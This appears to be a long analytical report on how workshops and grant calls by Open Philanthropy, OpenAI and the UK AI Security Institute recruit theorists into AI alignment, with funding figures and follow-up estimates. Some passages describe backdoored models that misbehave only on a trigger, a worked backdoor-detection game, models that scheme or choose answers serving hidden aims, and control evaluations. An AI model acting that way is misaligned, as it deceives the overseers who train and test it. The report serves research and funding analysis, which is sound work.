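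The small sessions at Scialog strongly influenced whom participants chose to work with, but the factor of 8.7 does not show whether they would otherwise have found a collaborator elsewhere. Participants came expecting to write a proposal with someone new, and the funder had money available. A proposal written on the last afternoon is also much easier to produce than a paper.

Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its 2012 annual meeting. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2018) used the cancellation as a natural experiment to test whether a meeting adds collaborations at all. According to Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* (2017), the researchers concluded that 76 papers went unwritten. Thousands of political scientists normally attend the meeting, so the loss per person was tiny. The pandemic provides weaker evidence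 of the same effect. *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* reports that new co-authorships on papers unrelated to COVID-19 fell by roughly 5% in 2020, but cancelled conferences were only one of many disruptions that year.

None of this research followed people into a new field, which is harder than finding a new co-author. But it suggests that organisers should assign strangers to small groups rather than rely on long breaks. Replacing two of the April 2025 lectures with four half-hour sessions, each with one alignment researcher and two or three theorists, would have cost almost nothing. Organisers could also assign the groups at random to make the effect measurable. *Engineering serendipity* did something similar at a medical imaging symposium in 2012. It randomly assigned scientists to rooms, used electronic badges to record who talked to whom, and followed their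 publications for six years.

### STOC, Sydney and London

By 2026 theorists were organising such events at their own conferences. Golowich, Allen Liu and Abhishek Shetty ran a workshop on theory in trustworthy AI at STOC in Salt Lake City from 22 to 24 June. They argued in STOC's *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI* that generative AI had advanced largely without foundations from theorists, and that cryptography, social choice theory, learning theory and statistics were already producing practical tools for it.

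The location matters because the people who write tenure letters go to STOC. A workshop there gives a subject some standing with them, though a talk in it counts for much less than a paper in the main programme. This workshop's slot was modest, and the STOC programme shows it running from 8:30 to 10:30 on the Monday morning, alongside three others. It also covered topics beyond alignment, including tracing a model's behaviour to its training data and verifying whether content is AI-generated. STOC's *Workshops* lists two more events on language models or AI at the same meeting, one about understanding the models and one about whether AI can do theory. Theorists are clearly interested in AI, but much of that interest has nothing to do with alignment.

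Mathematicians have been doing the same. Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson organised a focus period in Sydney in November 2025, *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*. It included teaching, beginning with an introduction to Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of prediction. A week in, Murfet chaired a question-and-answer session with Edmund Lau of AISI, who had helped to lead the Alignment Project's call in learning theory (University of Sydney's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*). Newcomers could question someone who knew what the funder wanted, a more direct contact than the Berkeley agenda offered. IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, scheduled a week in August and September 2026 on the theory of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks (IPAM's *Foundations of Interpretability*).

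AISI's own workshop, in London from 29 to 31 October 2025, had the most explicit recruiting aim of any of these events. Irving (2025) advertised it in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, a message to users of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. He wrote that a core theme was bringing more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics, other areas of theory and software verification into safety work, including people new to it. When the first person to reply asked why complexity theory was included, Irving linked to the research agenda. AISI offered some travel support and allocated its limited places by fit. Aaronson gave his talk on theory and alignment there by video.

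### Who published on alignment afterwards

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, July 2025) comes closest to a product of the Berkeley series. In it, Goldwasser and five co-authors proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that filters placed outside a language model cannot always make it safe. They respond at length to Bengio's proposal to use AI systems without goals of their own as safety guardrails. Bengio had given a special lecture at the April workshop, and Goldwasser had spoken two days later on lessons for AI safety from the theory of cryptography.

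The workshop may not have prompted the paper. Bengio's proposal had been public since February, the acknowledgements mention no workshop, and three months is a short time to produce a set of impossibility theorems. Greg Gluch, one of the co-authors, was a postdoc at the Simons Institute working with Goldwasser, so the two did not need a workshop to meet. Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum, also co-authors, may be newer to alignment. If so, a co-author is more likely than the workshop to have recruited them.

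The 24-month window for the August 2023 workshop closed in August 2025. Goldwasser's paper falls just inside it, but she was not an outside researcher. Two other speakers from that week later became involved in alignment. Adam Kalai co-founded RESI, and Surya Ganguli won a share of an Alignment Project grant 30 months after the workshop. There is no sign that either was acting on something he heard there.

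Golowich is the clearest sign of recruitment from the October 2024 workshop, whose follow-up window closed in October 2026. He spoke there and was organising a workshop 20 months later, but he was already working on watermarks when he spoke, and organising a workshop is not research.

The Simons series has no persistence rate, and the list of speakers isn't enough to calculate one. Neither the institute nor IVADO appears to have published a follow-up. IVADO's account came out less than four weeks after the April workshop, too early for papers, and describes themes and impressions. IVADO also gave no costs, so the cost per recruit can't be calculated.

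A follow-up can be simple. The organisers of a conference on prison health surveyed 137 past presenters in 2014, and *The academic and health policy conference on correctional health* reports an average of 1.3 publications and 1.1 new collaborations related to the work they had presented. These are the presenters' own counts, with no comparison group, but alignment workshops have not produced even this much evidence.

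AISI is in a better position because its event was invitation-only, so it has a guest list that it can check from the end of October 2027. Some of the guests may well hold Alignment Project grants by then, and it will be hard to separate the effect of the three days in London from the effect of the grants.

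## Calls for proposals from foundations and companies

A grant, unlike a workshop, can pay for a year or more of a theorist's time. The main philanthropic example in alignment is a 2025 call from Open Philanthropy, which is financed mostly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40m on technical AI safety research over five months.

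### The steps of the 2025 call

The funder's staff first chose 21 research areas with their technical advisers. They starred eight favourites, marked three others as facing a high bar, and left ten unmarked. They admitted that the list leaned towards subjects their evaluators knew and that it did not rank areas by importance. Drafting the entries for such a call is slow. The training programme MATS offers places on the funder's technical team, and its *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* mentions long literature reviews and consultations with many outsiders.

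The staff then wrote a guide for applicants, which Open Philanthropy (2025) presented as a resource for technical people getting started in alignment, with links to hundreds of papers and about 100 example projects. Each entry explains a problem and describes what a good proposal would contain. A theorist who knows nobody in the field can use the guide to answer some of the questions a newcomer at a workshop could ask the speaker, such as what people have already tried.

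Applicants first wrote a 300-word expression of interest, and the staff aimed to reply within two weeks. The staff encouraged applications even from people who had barely thought about the topics or weren't sure they would accept a grant. An expression of interest takes an afternoon, while a full proposal can take weeks, so a curious complexity theorist could apply without much work.

Asking for so little work brings in more applications, which staff then have to read. The deadline was 15 April 2025, but the staff kept the form open until 15 July for applicants they had asked to revise. They also accepted late entries from others, but held them to a high standard and replied more slowly. In the original version of the call, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), the staff hoped to decide within about two months of an application, but they later counted the two months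 from when the full proposal arrived.

Applicants who passed the first stage sent a research plan, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, the staff expected to need only these documents and a short video call, while larger grants required more discussion. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5m. They could pay for a project of six months to two years, a new organisation or the start-up costs of an academic's first laboratory. Start-up money seems well suited to recruiting theorists, because new professors are about to choose their first students and the topics on which they will seek tenure.

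Renewal is less predictable. Coefficient Giving renews grants to organisations it knows well, sometimes very generously. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a three-year renewal of $68m for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, more than double what the group had received in the previous four years. A professor with a two-year project would find renewal harder to predict. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the funder usually finds its grantees through its own research instead of through applications.

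### What Open Philanthropy wanted from theorists

Four of the 21 areas were mainly theoretical or conceptual, and the staff treated them very differently.

| Area | Standing | The work |
|---|---|---|
| White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour | Favoured | Estimate the probability of an output too rare to find by sampling |
| Theoretical study of inductive biases | Unmarked | Explain which of the many functions that fit the data a network learns |
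| Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI | High bar | Examine arguments about risk, or the nature of agency |
| New moonshots for aligning superintelligence | High bar | Develop an entirely new research agenda |

In *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to this call, Open Philanthropy's staff called white-box estimation a favourite for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds. In this call, the term meant using knowledge of a network's internal activity to estimate the probability of a particular rare output, even one that random sampling would almost never find. Suppose a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, but the model would fail about once a day if it handled a billion requests a day.

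Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center had studied two ways round this. In importance sampling, the tester picks inputs that make the failure more likely, then corrects the estimate to account for that choice. Activation extrapolation uses the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs to predict what happens on unusual ones.

In a simplified example of extrapolation, a score measures how strongly the model prefers the bad output to its best alternative, so the bad output appears only when the score is above zero. On 10,000 ordinary inputs, the score averages −12 with a standard deviation of 2, which puts zero six standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the probability of exceeding zero is about one in a billion, and the tester has estimated it without seeing a failure. But nobody has checked that the bell curve holds that far from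 the average, and if it doesn't, the estimate could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

Importance sampling did better than extrapolation in Wu and Hilton's tests, but the staff preferred extrapolation because it might work for failures so rare that no search would find them. They also asked applicants to test their methods on cases where brute-force sampling could still find the right answer, which gives probabilists a well-defined problem and a way to check their progress.

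A network's inductive biases are the tendencies that make training settle on one function when many others fit the same data. The staff hoped a theory of these biases might show how likely a model is to scheme, meaning to behave well in training while pursuing some other goal. One suggested project, which a complexity theorist could start immediately, was to work out these biases for Boolean circuits and build up from there.

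But applicants had to avoid relying heavily on unrealistic assumptions and check that real networks did not commonly violate their claims. The staff also preferred, where possible, to answer questions about today's language models by experiment rather than mathematics. When someone asked under the announcement by Open Philanthropy (2025) what made proposals fail, one answer was that the team had no experience of machine-learning projects and should work with someone who did. A theorist without an experimental colleague was therefore at a disadvantage even in the areas meant for theorists.

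The staff said they set a high bar for the conceptual work because the topic had historically had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". They added that they might lack the expertise to recognize useful proposals. The moonshots had a similar warning, but applicants could request a planning grant of three or six months to develop a full proposal, an attractive option for newcomers. Applicants needed a record of progress in a difficult field with little feedback, which many mathematicians have.

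The biggest omission was theory about oversight. Debate appeared under control evaluations, which are experiments where one team uses a model to try to sabotage a task and another team tries to stop it. None of the 21 areas was devoted to complexity theory, cryptography or economic theory. The staff were willing to fund some work outside their list, and in May 2025 they awarded $1.65m for Scott Aaronson's research on AI safety and complexity theory at UT Austin. But a less well-known theorist reading the list could reasonably have concluded that the call didn't cover their work.

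### How much went to theory and to newcomers

The call was part of a rapid expansion in Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety funding. The funder's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that this funding rose from $46m in 2024 to $157m in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants, and credits the call with helping. The 2025 figure covers all the funder's technical safety grants, not just those made through the call.

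Very little of the earlier money can have gone to theory. An analysis of the $28m in technical grants recorded for 2024 found that 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, a figure Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* confirms. That left about $9m for everything else. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, using its own categories, put 2024 spending on alignment and oversight at around $12m.

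Theory's share of the 2025 funding can only be roughly estimated. The *Grants Database* of Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, lists each grant's title, recipient, topic, date and amount, but not whether the work was theoretical or what field the recipient came from. Aaronson's grant alone is about 1% of the $157m. If the funder had divided the money equally among the 21 areas, white-box estimation and inductive biases would together have received almost 10%. The true share is probably between these figures and closer to 1%, since seven of the eight favourite areas were experimental.

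Newcomers are even harder to count, but one small grant was clearly meant for a newcomer. Longterm Wiki's *Johns Hopkins University — Course Buyouts* records $94,600, awarded in April 2025, to relieve Anqi Liu of teaching so that she could explore and prepare for AI safety work. The grant also paid for a retreat on the subject for Liu and her doctoral students. Liu is a machine-learning researcher, but a theorist could use such a grant in the same way. The average technical grant in 2025 was under $800,000, enough to pay for about eight grants of this size.

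The funder also gave $1.1m to Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, to collaborate with external researchers on projects related to the call, according to Good Ventures. This could help a theorist who has a good idea but has never trained a model. More conventional university grants were worth several hundred thousand dollars each. In December 2025, for example, the University of Waterloo announced a two-year grant of $412,500 for work on making AI systems safer (*Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*, 2025).

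### OpenAI's Fast Grants and other calls

OpenAI had tried something similar in December 2023. Its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, launched a $10m programme of Fast Grants with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Universities, non-profits and individuals could ask for between $100,000 and $2m. Graduate students could apply for one-year fellowships of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applications closed on 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised answers within four weeks. Applicants did not need experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was actively looking for people new to the subject.

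The $10m could pay for at most 100 grants at the minimum of $100,000, or five at the maximum of $2m. OpenAI's topics included scalable oversight, interpretability and weak-to-strong generalisation, which drew theorists most visibly. Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced weak-to-strong generalisation on the day the grants opened. They trained a strong model on labels from a much weaker one, which stood in for human supervisors, and found that the strong model often outperformed the weak one.

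Moses Charikar, a well-known algorithms researcher at Stanford, soon explained part of this with Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). Let f be the truth, w the weak model's answers and s the strong model's answers after training on w. Under their assumptions,

E[(s − f)²] ≤ E[(w − f)²] − E[(s − w)²].

The strong model's average squared error is lower than the weak model's by at least the amount of disagreement between them. If the weak model's error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.04, the strong model's error is at most 0.06. The proof is geometric. Training picks the strong model s as the point closest to the weak model w in a convex set of functions that contains the truth f. The angle at s between w and f is therefore at least a right angle, and Pythagoras's theorem becomes an inequality. The result requires that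 the strong model can represent the truth and that the set is convex. Training an entire neural network does not guarantee convexity.

The paper came out in May 2024, about three months after applications closed, so the published problem probably prompted it more than any grant did. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team the same month, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. OpenAI had announced the team less than a year earlier and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. There was no second round of Fast Grants. OpenAI has since put money into AISI's fund instead.

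Other company money has mostly gone to experimental topics. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs the AI Safety Fund, which gave more than $5m to 11 recipients in one round. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund's calls covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. Companies need tests in these areas for products they are about to release, whereas a theorem about debate may never be useful to them.

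Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, focuses on academic research and may suit theorists better. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts 27 of its AI safety grants in 2025, worth $10m in total and averaging about $370,000. Open Philanthropy's guide directed people interested in white-box estimation to an earlier Schmidt call, so theorists in at least that area could apply to two funders. The foundation's next call, *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), closed on 17 May 2026. It offered grants of up to $1m in one tier and $1m to $5m or more in another, over one to three years. The totals don't show how many theorists Schmidt Sciences has funded or how many of them were new to alignment.

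### The price of changing a scientist's topic

Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* is still the best evidence on how much funding changes what scientists work on. Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, used data from the NIH, which lets biomedical scientists propose their own topics but also issues targeted calls. He measured how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier publications, then estimated how that similarity and the money available affected the likelihood of applying. Together, the two effects imply how much more money it takes to get a scientist to apply for work further from their own.

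Suppose, as an invented example, that doubling the award brings in 40% more applicants, and that moving the topic one step further from their existing work halves the number. Two doublings multiply the number of applicants by 1.4 × 1.4, or about two, so the funder must offer four times as much money to make up for one step. Myers found that the actual price was high too. But he also estimated how productive the grants were, and concluded that the extra cost of targeted research might be more than offset by the higher productivity of the scientists who pursued it.

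The price of getting theorists to change topic could be quite different. A biologist who switches may need new equipment, new animals and staff with different skills, whereas a complexity theorist who takes up debate can keep the same equipment. Switching should therefore require less new spending for theorists, but most of what they give up is the benefit of years of specialised training and a reputation among people who may not care about alignment. A larger grant does little to make up for either, and a theorist with enough money for two students and some free time has limited use for another $1m.

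So theorists may need less money to change topic and still respond weakly to larger awards. If so, a funder should pay for teaching relief, students and postdocs, and then bring the topic closer to what theorists already do instead of raising the amount further. Weak-to-strong generalisation did this well, because a learning theorist could recognise it as a problem about noisy labels. But a topic close to existing work also attracts people who only have to relabel what they already do. Myers's estimates cover who applies for targeted money, so they don't show how many applicants stay with the topic.

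### When the funder changes its mind

A theorist who moves into alignment on a two-year grant will need someone to fund the work in the third year. OpenAI's programme shows how quickly a funder's interest can change, and foundations are not necessarily safer. The FTX Future Fund had made grants for AI safety before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it failed in November 2022. Open Philanthropy then invited applications from researchers who had lost funding. Longterm Wiki's *University of Maryland — Research on Neural Network Generalization* describes one of the replacement grants, which gave $350,000 over three years to Tom Goldstein's work on how neural networks generalise.

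Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning closed on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the fund behind the call. It continued to review the proposals but expected to support fewer than planned. A theorist who had spent weeks learning a new subject to write a proposal would have had good reason not to apply again.

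Funding for technical AI safety has grown and changed form. The 2025 call came with a warning that priorities would probably shift, and by 2026 Coefficient Giving was making much larger grants and helping to start new organisations. It approved $160m for Irving's organisation, Resolution, which is four times the planned budget of the 2025 call. It also approved an initial $10m to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

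This is probably good for theory as a whole, but less so for a professor who wants to try alignment without leaving a university. Such a professor now depends more on being hired or invited by one of these organisations. Coefficient Giving's later calls did not replace the 2025 one. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) relayed an invitation in March 2026 for projects that build capacity to address AI risks, and a scheme called Project Tailwind seeks founders of new organisations.

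Staff changes matter too, because the funder relies on a few people's judgement. By 2026 a typical grant needed approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This made decisions fast. Tsimerman's grant, for example, took 12 days from the first conversation. But if the only grantmaker who understands a theorist's work leaves, the theorist may have to start again with someone who doesn't. Several long-serving specialists in AI strategy, including Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, left the funder in 2025.

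Few other funders are as large as Coefficient Giving. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that it gave about $400m for AI safety in 2025, compared with $60m from Longview Philanthropy, the next largest on the *Bulletin*'s list. A funder of that size could reduce the risk by committing to three years from the start or by promising a final year's support if it drops a topic. Either promise would commit money only to people it had already chosen to fund.

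### Have the grantees kept going?

None of these calls has a persistence rate, and it is too early to calculate one for most of the funding. The 24-month check is due in December 2027 for a six-month project that began in June 2025, and in mid-2029 for a two-year project that began then. It is due in 2027 for graduate students who took up one-year OpenAI fellowships in spring 2024.

Of the named grantees, Liu is the most likely to have been newly recruited to the field. If the teaching relief covered the 2025–26 academic year, an evaluator should look in mid-2028 for safety papers by Liu that the grant did not pay for, and later for former students who have continued in the field. Aaronson had already worked at OpenAI, so his grant can show whether money keeps a theorist in the field, and perhaps whether his students stay, but not that the call recruited him. Goldstein already had a grant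 in the area before receiving Open Philanthropy's.

Pabbaraju provides the clearest evidence of continued theoretical work. In 2025 he and a new co-author, Abhijeet Mulgund, extended the inequality beyond squared error in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. This second paper came out eight months after the first, and after OpenAI had closed the team that posed the problem. But neither paper is good evidence that the grants worked. The stated problem and a striking experiment may have been enough to prompt the research, and OpenAI could have published the problem and the experiment without spending $10m.

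Coefficient Giving could find out what its own call added, because it should still have the expressions of interest. In Mancuso and Broström's Swedish study, writing a full proposal may have drawn even rejected applicants into the topic, but writing a 300-word expression of interest is much less likely to do so. Applicants rejected at that stage were probably weaker on average, but staff could match them with grantees by field, seniority and earlier publications, and compare what both groups are working on in 2029.

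## Calls for proposals from governments

The British government's AI Security Institute launched a call for proposals, the Alignment Project, with £15m on 30 July 2025, two weeks after Open Philanthropy's 2025 form closed. The call had separate sections for complexity theory, cryptography and economic theory, none of which had its own area in Open Philanthropy's list. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI. That is about $36m, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy had planned to spend.

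The institute leads the fund on behalf of a coalition that also includes Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The UK government named seven advisers, two of whom are theorists, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, who works on complexity theory at Boston University. Lincoln told the AI Security Institute that provable guarantees suit problems where a solution "must be robust to optimization pressure". Training pushes a system towards whatever scores well, so the system tends to find any gap in an informal safeguard.

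### Questions sorted by discipline

The project's list of questions is the part other funders could most easily copy. The staff sorted it by academic discipline instead of by alignment problem, so a cryptographer can find a question without first learning how alignment researchers divide up their subject. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists information theory and cryptography first, followed by complexity theory, economic theory and game theory, probabilistic methods and learning theory. Experimental subjects such as interpretability and benchmark design come later. The AI Security Institute's staff advise readers of *Our priority research areas* to skip to their own field.

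Some sections are much fuller than others, mostly because the staff and their collaborators had worked more on those subjects. The complexity theory section has nine topics, nearly all with a short summary, a reason the problem matters, example subproblems and suggested reading.

UK AISI lists ten subproblems on debate alone. One concerns the estimator, the player in prover-estimator debate who assigns probabilities to the other player's claims. The known bound on the size of the circuit it needs is a product of several factors, and the staff ask whether someone can remove one or prove that the bound is tight. Complexity theorists routinely work on questions of this kind. Another subproblem concerns a proof that relies on an exponential-time algorithm. The staff suspect that this is unavoidable and ask for a proof or a counterexample.

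Other topics need more work before anyone can prove a theorem. For example, a model asked for research advice may have many equally good answers and could choose the one that serves a hidden aim. Requiring the answer's hash, a numerical fingerprint of the text, to begin with ten binary zeros would restrict only the wording, because the model could rephrase its preferred answer until a version passed, which would take about 1,000 attempts on average. The staff would like to restrict the answer's substance, but that first requires a definition of "substance".

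### One of the backdoor questions, step by step

The backdoor topic starts from the risk that a system behaves well throughout training and testing and does harm only when its trigger appears after release. Some subproblems, such as "What other methods could work against backdoors?", are too broad for a newcomer. One precise subproblem is to find a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, for which the call cites a 2024 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues.

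That paper defines "defendable" through a game. An attacker starts with a clean function f and makes a backdoored version f* that matches f on all but a tiny fraction ε of inputs but must differ on a randomly chosen trigger input. A defender then receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with its trigger, and has to tell which. A class of functions is efficiently defendable if a fast algorithm nearly always gets this right when ε is small enough. It is efficiently learnable if a fast algorithm can closely approximate any function in the class from random examples.

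Every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The defender runs the suspect function on many random inputs, trains a copy on the answers, and checks whether the copy and the original agree on the given input. Suppose the clean function f and the backdoored function f* differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, where ε is one in a million, and the defender uses 10,000 examples. The chance that any example falls where f and f* differ is at most 1%, so the copy almost certainly learns the clean function even if the defender was given the backdoored one. If the copy is wrong on 1% of inputs, it still gives the clean answer at a random trigger about 99% of the time. The backdoored function gives a different answer there, so the defender can detect the backdoor from the mismatch.

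This defence isn't much use in practice, because anyone who can train a clean copy doesn't need the suspect model. It also doesn't use the function's full description (for a neural network, its weights), which the defender has. The open question is therefore whether defenders can protect themselves by reading the description in some natural case where relearning the function would take too long. A learning theorist could start on this question immediately, without needing an opinion about superintelligence.

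The random trigger makes the problem tractable but limits what a solution would show, because a misaligned model might react to a very unusual situation that random sampling would practically never produce. Elsewhere in the list, the staff suggest restricting the model's top-level structure to a small circuit, even if nobody understands the parts it calls on. Most encryption needs large circuits, so they ask whether backdoors are still hard to detect in such a model.

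### From launch to the first grants

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage application process. Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to submit an expression of interest. It allowed up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the timetable and planned results, and 200 on the budget. Applicants also listed up to five pieces of earlier relevant work.

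The form was about four times as long as Open Philanthropy's, and the staff planned to reply within a week of the deadline. More than 800 people or teams applied, so replying on time could have meant reading almost a million words in seven days. At that speed, a reviewer can tell whether a proposal is on topic but would struggle to judge whether a lemma is new.

Proposals had to pass all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. Actionability required tangible results and a plan for getting them used. This is awkward for theorists, who can't promise to prove a conjecture by a deadline.

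Each shortlisted applicant then worked for about four weeks with a research sponsor, whom staff assigned by topic. The sponsor helped with the scope, methods, risks and budget but took no part in the final decision. A separate panel assessed the full applications, which were due on 15 October. For a theorist with no contacts in alignment, the four weeks with a sponsor, which came before any funding, may have been the most valuable part of the scheme. The roughly 700 applicants rejected at the first stage received no individual feedback.

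The staff planned to notify applicants between 5 and 19 November, but the government did not announce the grants until 20 February 2026. Some winners knew earlier. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, for example, announced its grant on 10 February (ELLIS Institute, 2026).

### Which terms suited newcomers

The call welcomed people who had never considered the subject. Grants normally ranged from £50,000 to £1m and covered all eligible costs, including pay for doctoral students' and postdocs' time on the project. The coalition also offered up to £5m in computing, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). Grantees could discuss their work with an alignment researcher from the AI Security Institute, typically once a month. The institute's staff said in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that they had no preference between theory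 and experiment. Open Philanthropy's staff, by contrast, had preferred experiments where an experiment could settle the question.

But several rules worked against the newcomers the call invited. Outside theorists have to learn a new subject, but grants could not pay for training because the staff expected teams to have the necessary skills already. The staff told a career changer who asked about credentials that approval was less likely without evidence of having delivered work in the field. Doctoral students could not normally lead a project. The funding agreement ended if a grant holder moved to another university, which is a risk for anyone without tenure. The funders paid monthly in arrears against milestones, which suits software development better than mathematics.

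The recommended length was four to six months for projects that the institute funded directly, and six to 24 months for those funded by other members of the coalition. The shorter period may reflect the British government's financial year, which ends in March. A professor could barely hire a postdoc in four months, let alone learn the literature on debate and prove something new. However, the staff agreed to allow for recruitment and later start dates.

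Some grants were more generous, such as the one to the ELLIS Institute, which pays five researchers to work full-time for two years. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that the Canadian funder would support four projects with up to C$165,000 (roughly £90,000) a year each. A coalition can raise more money than a single funder, but applicants to the same call may get quite different terms.

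### More than 800 applications for 60 grants

Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The 60 successful projects are in eight countries.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | 800+ | | |
| Shortlist | 101 | about 12.5% | about 12.5% |
| Grant | 60 | 59% | about 7.5% |

Nearly all the rejections came at the first stage. Applicants who went on to work with a sponsor had a better than even chance of being accepted.

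Dividing £27m by 60 gives an average grant of £450,000, but sources differ on whether the funders awarded all of that money. In February 2026, AISI described £27m as the total available and promised a second round. By August, it was saying that the first round alone had awarded over £27m to more than 60 projects. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, published by OpenAI, one of the funders, supports the August version. It says that OpenAI's £5.6m would pay for additional proposals that had already passed review in the current round, and that the money would not influence the selection.

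An average of £450,000 per project, based on the £27m, is more likely than £250,000, which assumes that the first round used only the original £15m. The £27m may include computing, though, and subtracting the full £5m for that would leave about £370,000 per project.

At £450,000 each, the original £15m would have covered only 33 projects. The partners who joined later therefore nearly doubled the number of grants. They could do this quickly because the proposals had already been reviewed. A smaller funder that wants to support theorists could do the same by offering to pay for the best proposals another funder had to turn down.

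### Theorists and newcomers among the winners

AISI's full list of awardees gives names and titles but doesn't show who is new to alignment. Public descriptions of eight awards, by the institute or the winners, allow a rough estimate of how many are.

Three of the awards went to Stanford, including the one to Silverstein and Ganguli. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Ben Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. Van Roy, a reinforcement learning theorist, had already worked on training language models from human preferences, so he is only partly a newcomer. The statistician John Duchi leads another Stanford project with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, which studies what data a system needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Two of the four Canadian awards went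 to Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, statisticians at an institute in Alberta, for work on making advanced AI more trustworthy and secure (Amii 2026).

| Lead researchers | Topic | Mainly theory? | New to alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Safe-by-design AI | No | No |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Whether models can tell that they are being tested | No | No |
| Van Roy | Mathematical model of misalignment | Yes | Partly |
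| Duchi, Van Roy and Johari | Data about honest preferences | Probably | Probably |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | A more predictable optimiser | Partly | Probably |
| Bergemann and Morris | Economic models of rules and information | Yes | Probably |
| Kong | Trustworthy AI | Unclear | Unclear |
| Jiang | Trustworthy AI | Unclear | Unclear |

About half of the eight projects are at least partly theoretical, and about half have leaders who are at least partly new to alignment. The sample is poor because AISI chose three of the projects to illustrate its range, and the other five come from institutions that publicise their grants. Even in a random sample, four out of eight would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 16% to 84%.

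The list of disciplines allows another rough estimate. Five of its dozen or so headings are theoretical, so if the 60 projects were spread evenly across the headings, about 25 would be theory projects. A reasonable guess is 20 to 30, or a third to a half of the total. Few theorists worked on alignment before 2025, so probably more than half of those projects have leaders from outside the field, which would make at least 10 teams and perhaps 20. By comparison, the Berkeley workshop of April 2025 had no outside theorist on its programme under the strict definition.

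### The missing second round

When the government announced the grants in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer. This was still on the project's website in March, but by August UK AISI had replaced it with a notice that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It does not appear to have announced a second round since.

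The notice directed readers to the AI Security Institute's general *Grants* page. In May that page featured the Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project for work on subjects such as cyberattacks, misuse and the safeguards on AI systems. A theorist with an idea about debate would have trouble fitting it to those subjects, and would get at most a fifth of the Alignment Project's normal maximum.

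There may have been no money for a second round if the first used up the whole £27m. Geoffrey Irving's move to Resolution may also have contributed. He was the institute's chief scientist when the project started, according to Transformer. Many of the complexity questions grew out of his work. Both explanations are guesses.

The break affects newcomers more than established alignment researchers, who know the other funders and can often get money without waiting for a call. Someone who first heard of the project in February could have spent the spring writing a proposal and then had nowhere to submit it. The staff had also told rejected applicants that they could revise their proposals and try again. Some people may have waited for the second call because the first ran from the end of July to early September, when many academics are away.

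By August, theorists had few other places to apply for funding. Schmidt Sciences had closed its call in May, and Coefficient Giving had turned to larger grants for organisations. Someone who was only curious about alignment would probably have gone back to their usual subject, since they lost nothing by doing so.

Current grant holders also have to look elsewhere for their next grant. British researchers in Madsen and Nielsen's study tended to drift back to their old topics when targeted funding ended, and the same could easily happen here. The missing round does at least make later evaluation more reliable, because grant holders still working on alignment in 2029 are unlikely to be doing so in the hope of a renewal.

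A funder unsure of its budget would do better not to announce a date. It could also reserve a small part of the money, say £1m out of £27m, for planning grants. That would cover 40 grants of £25,000, each giving a newcomer some teaching relief while they wait for the next large call.

### American and British calls for guarantees

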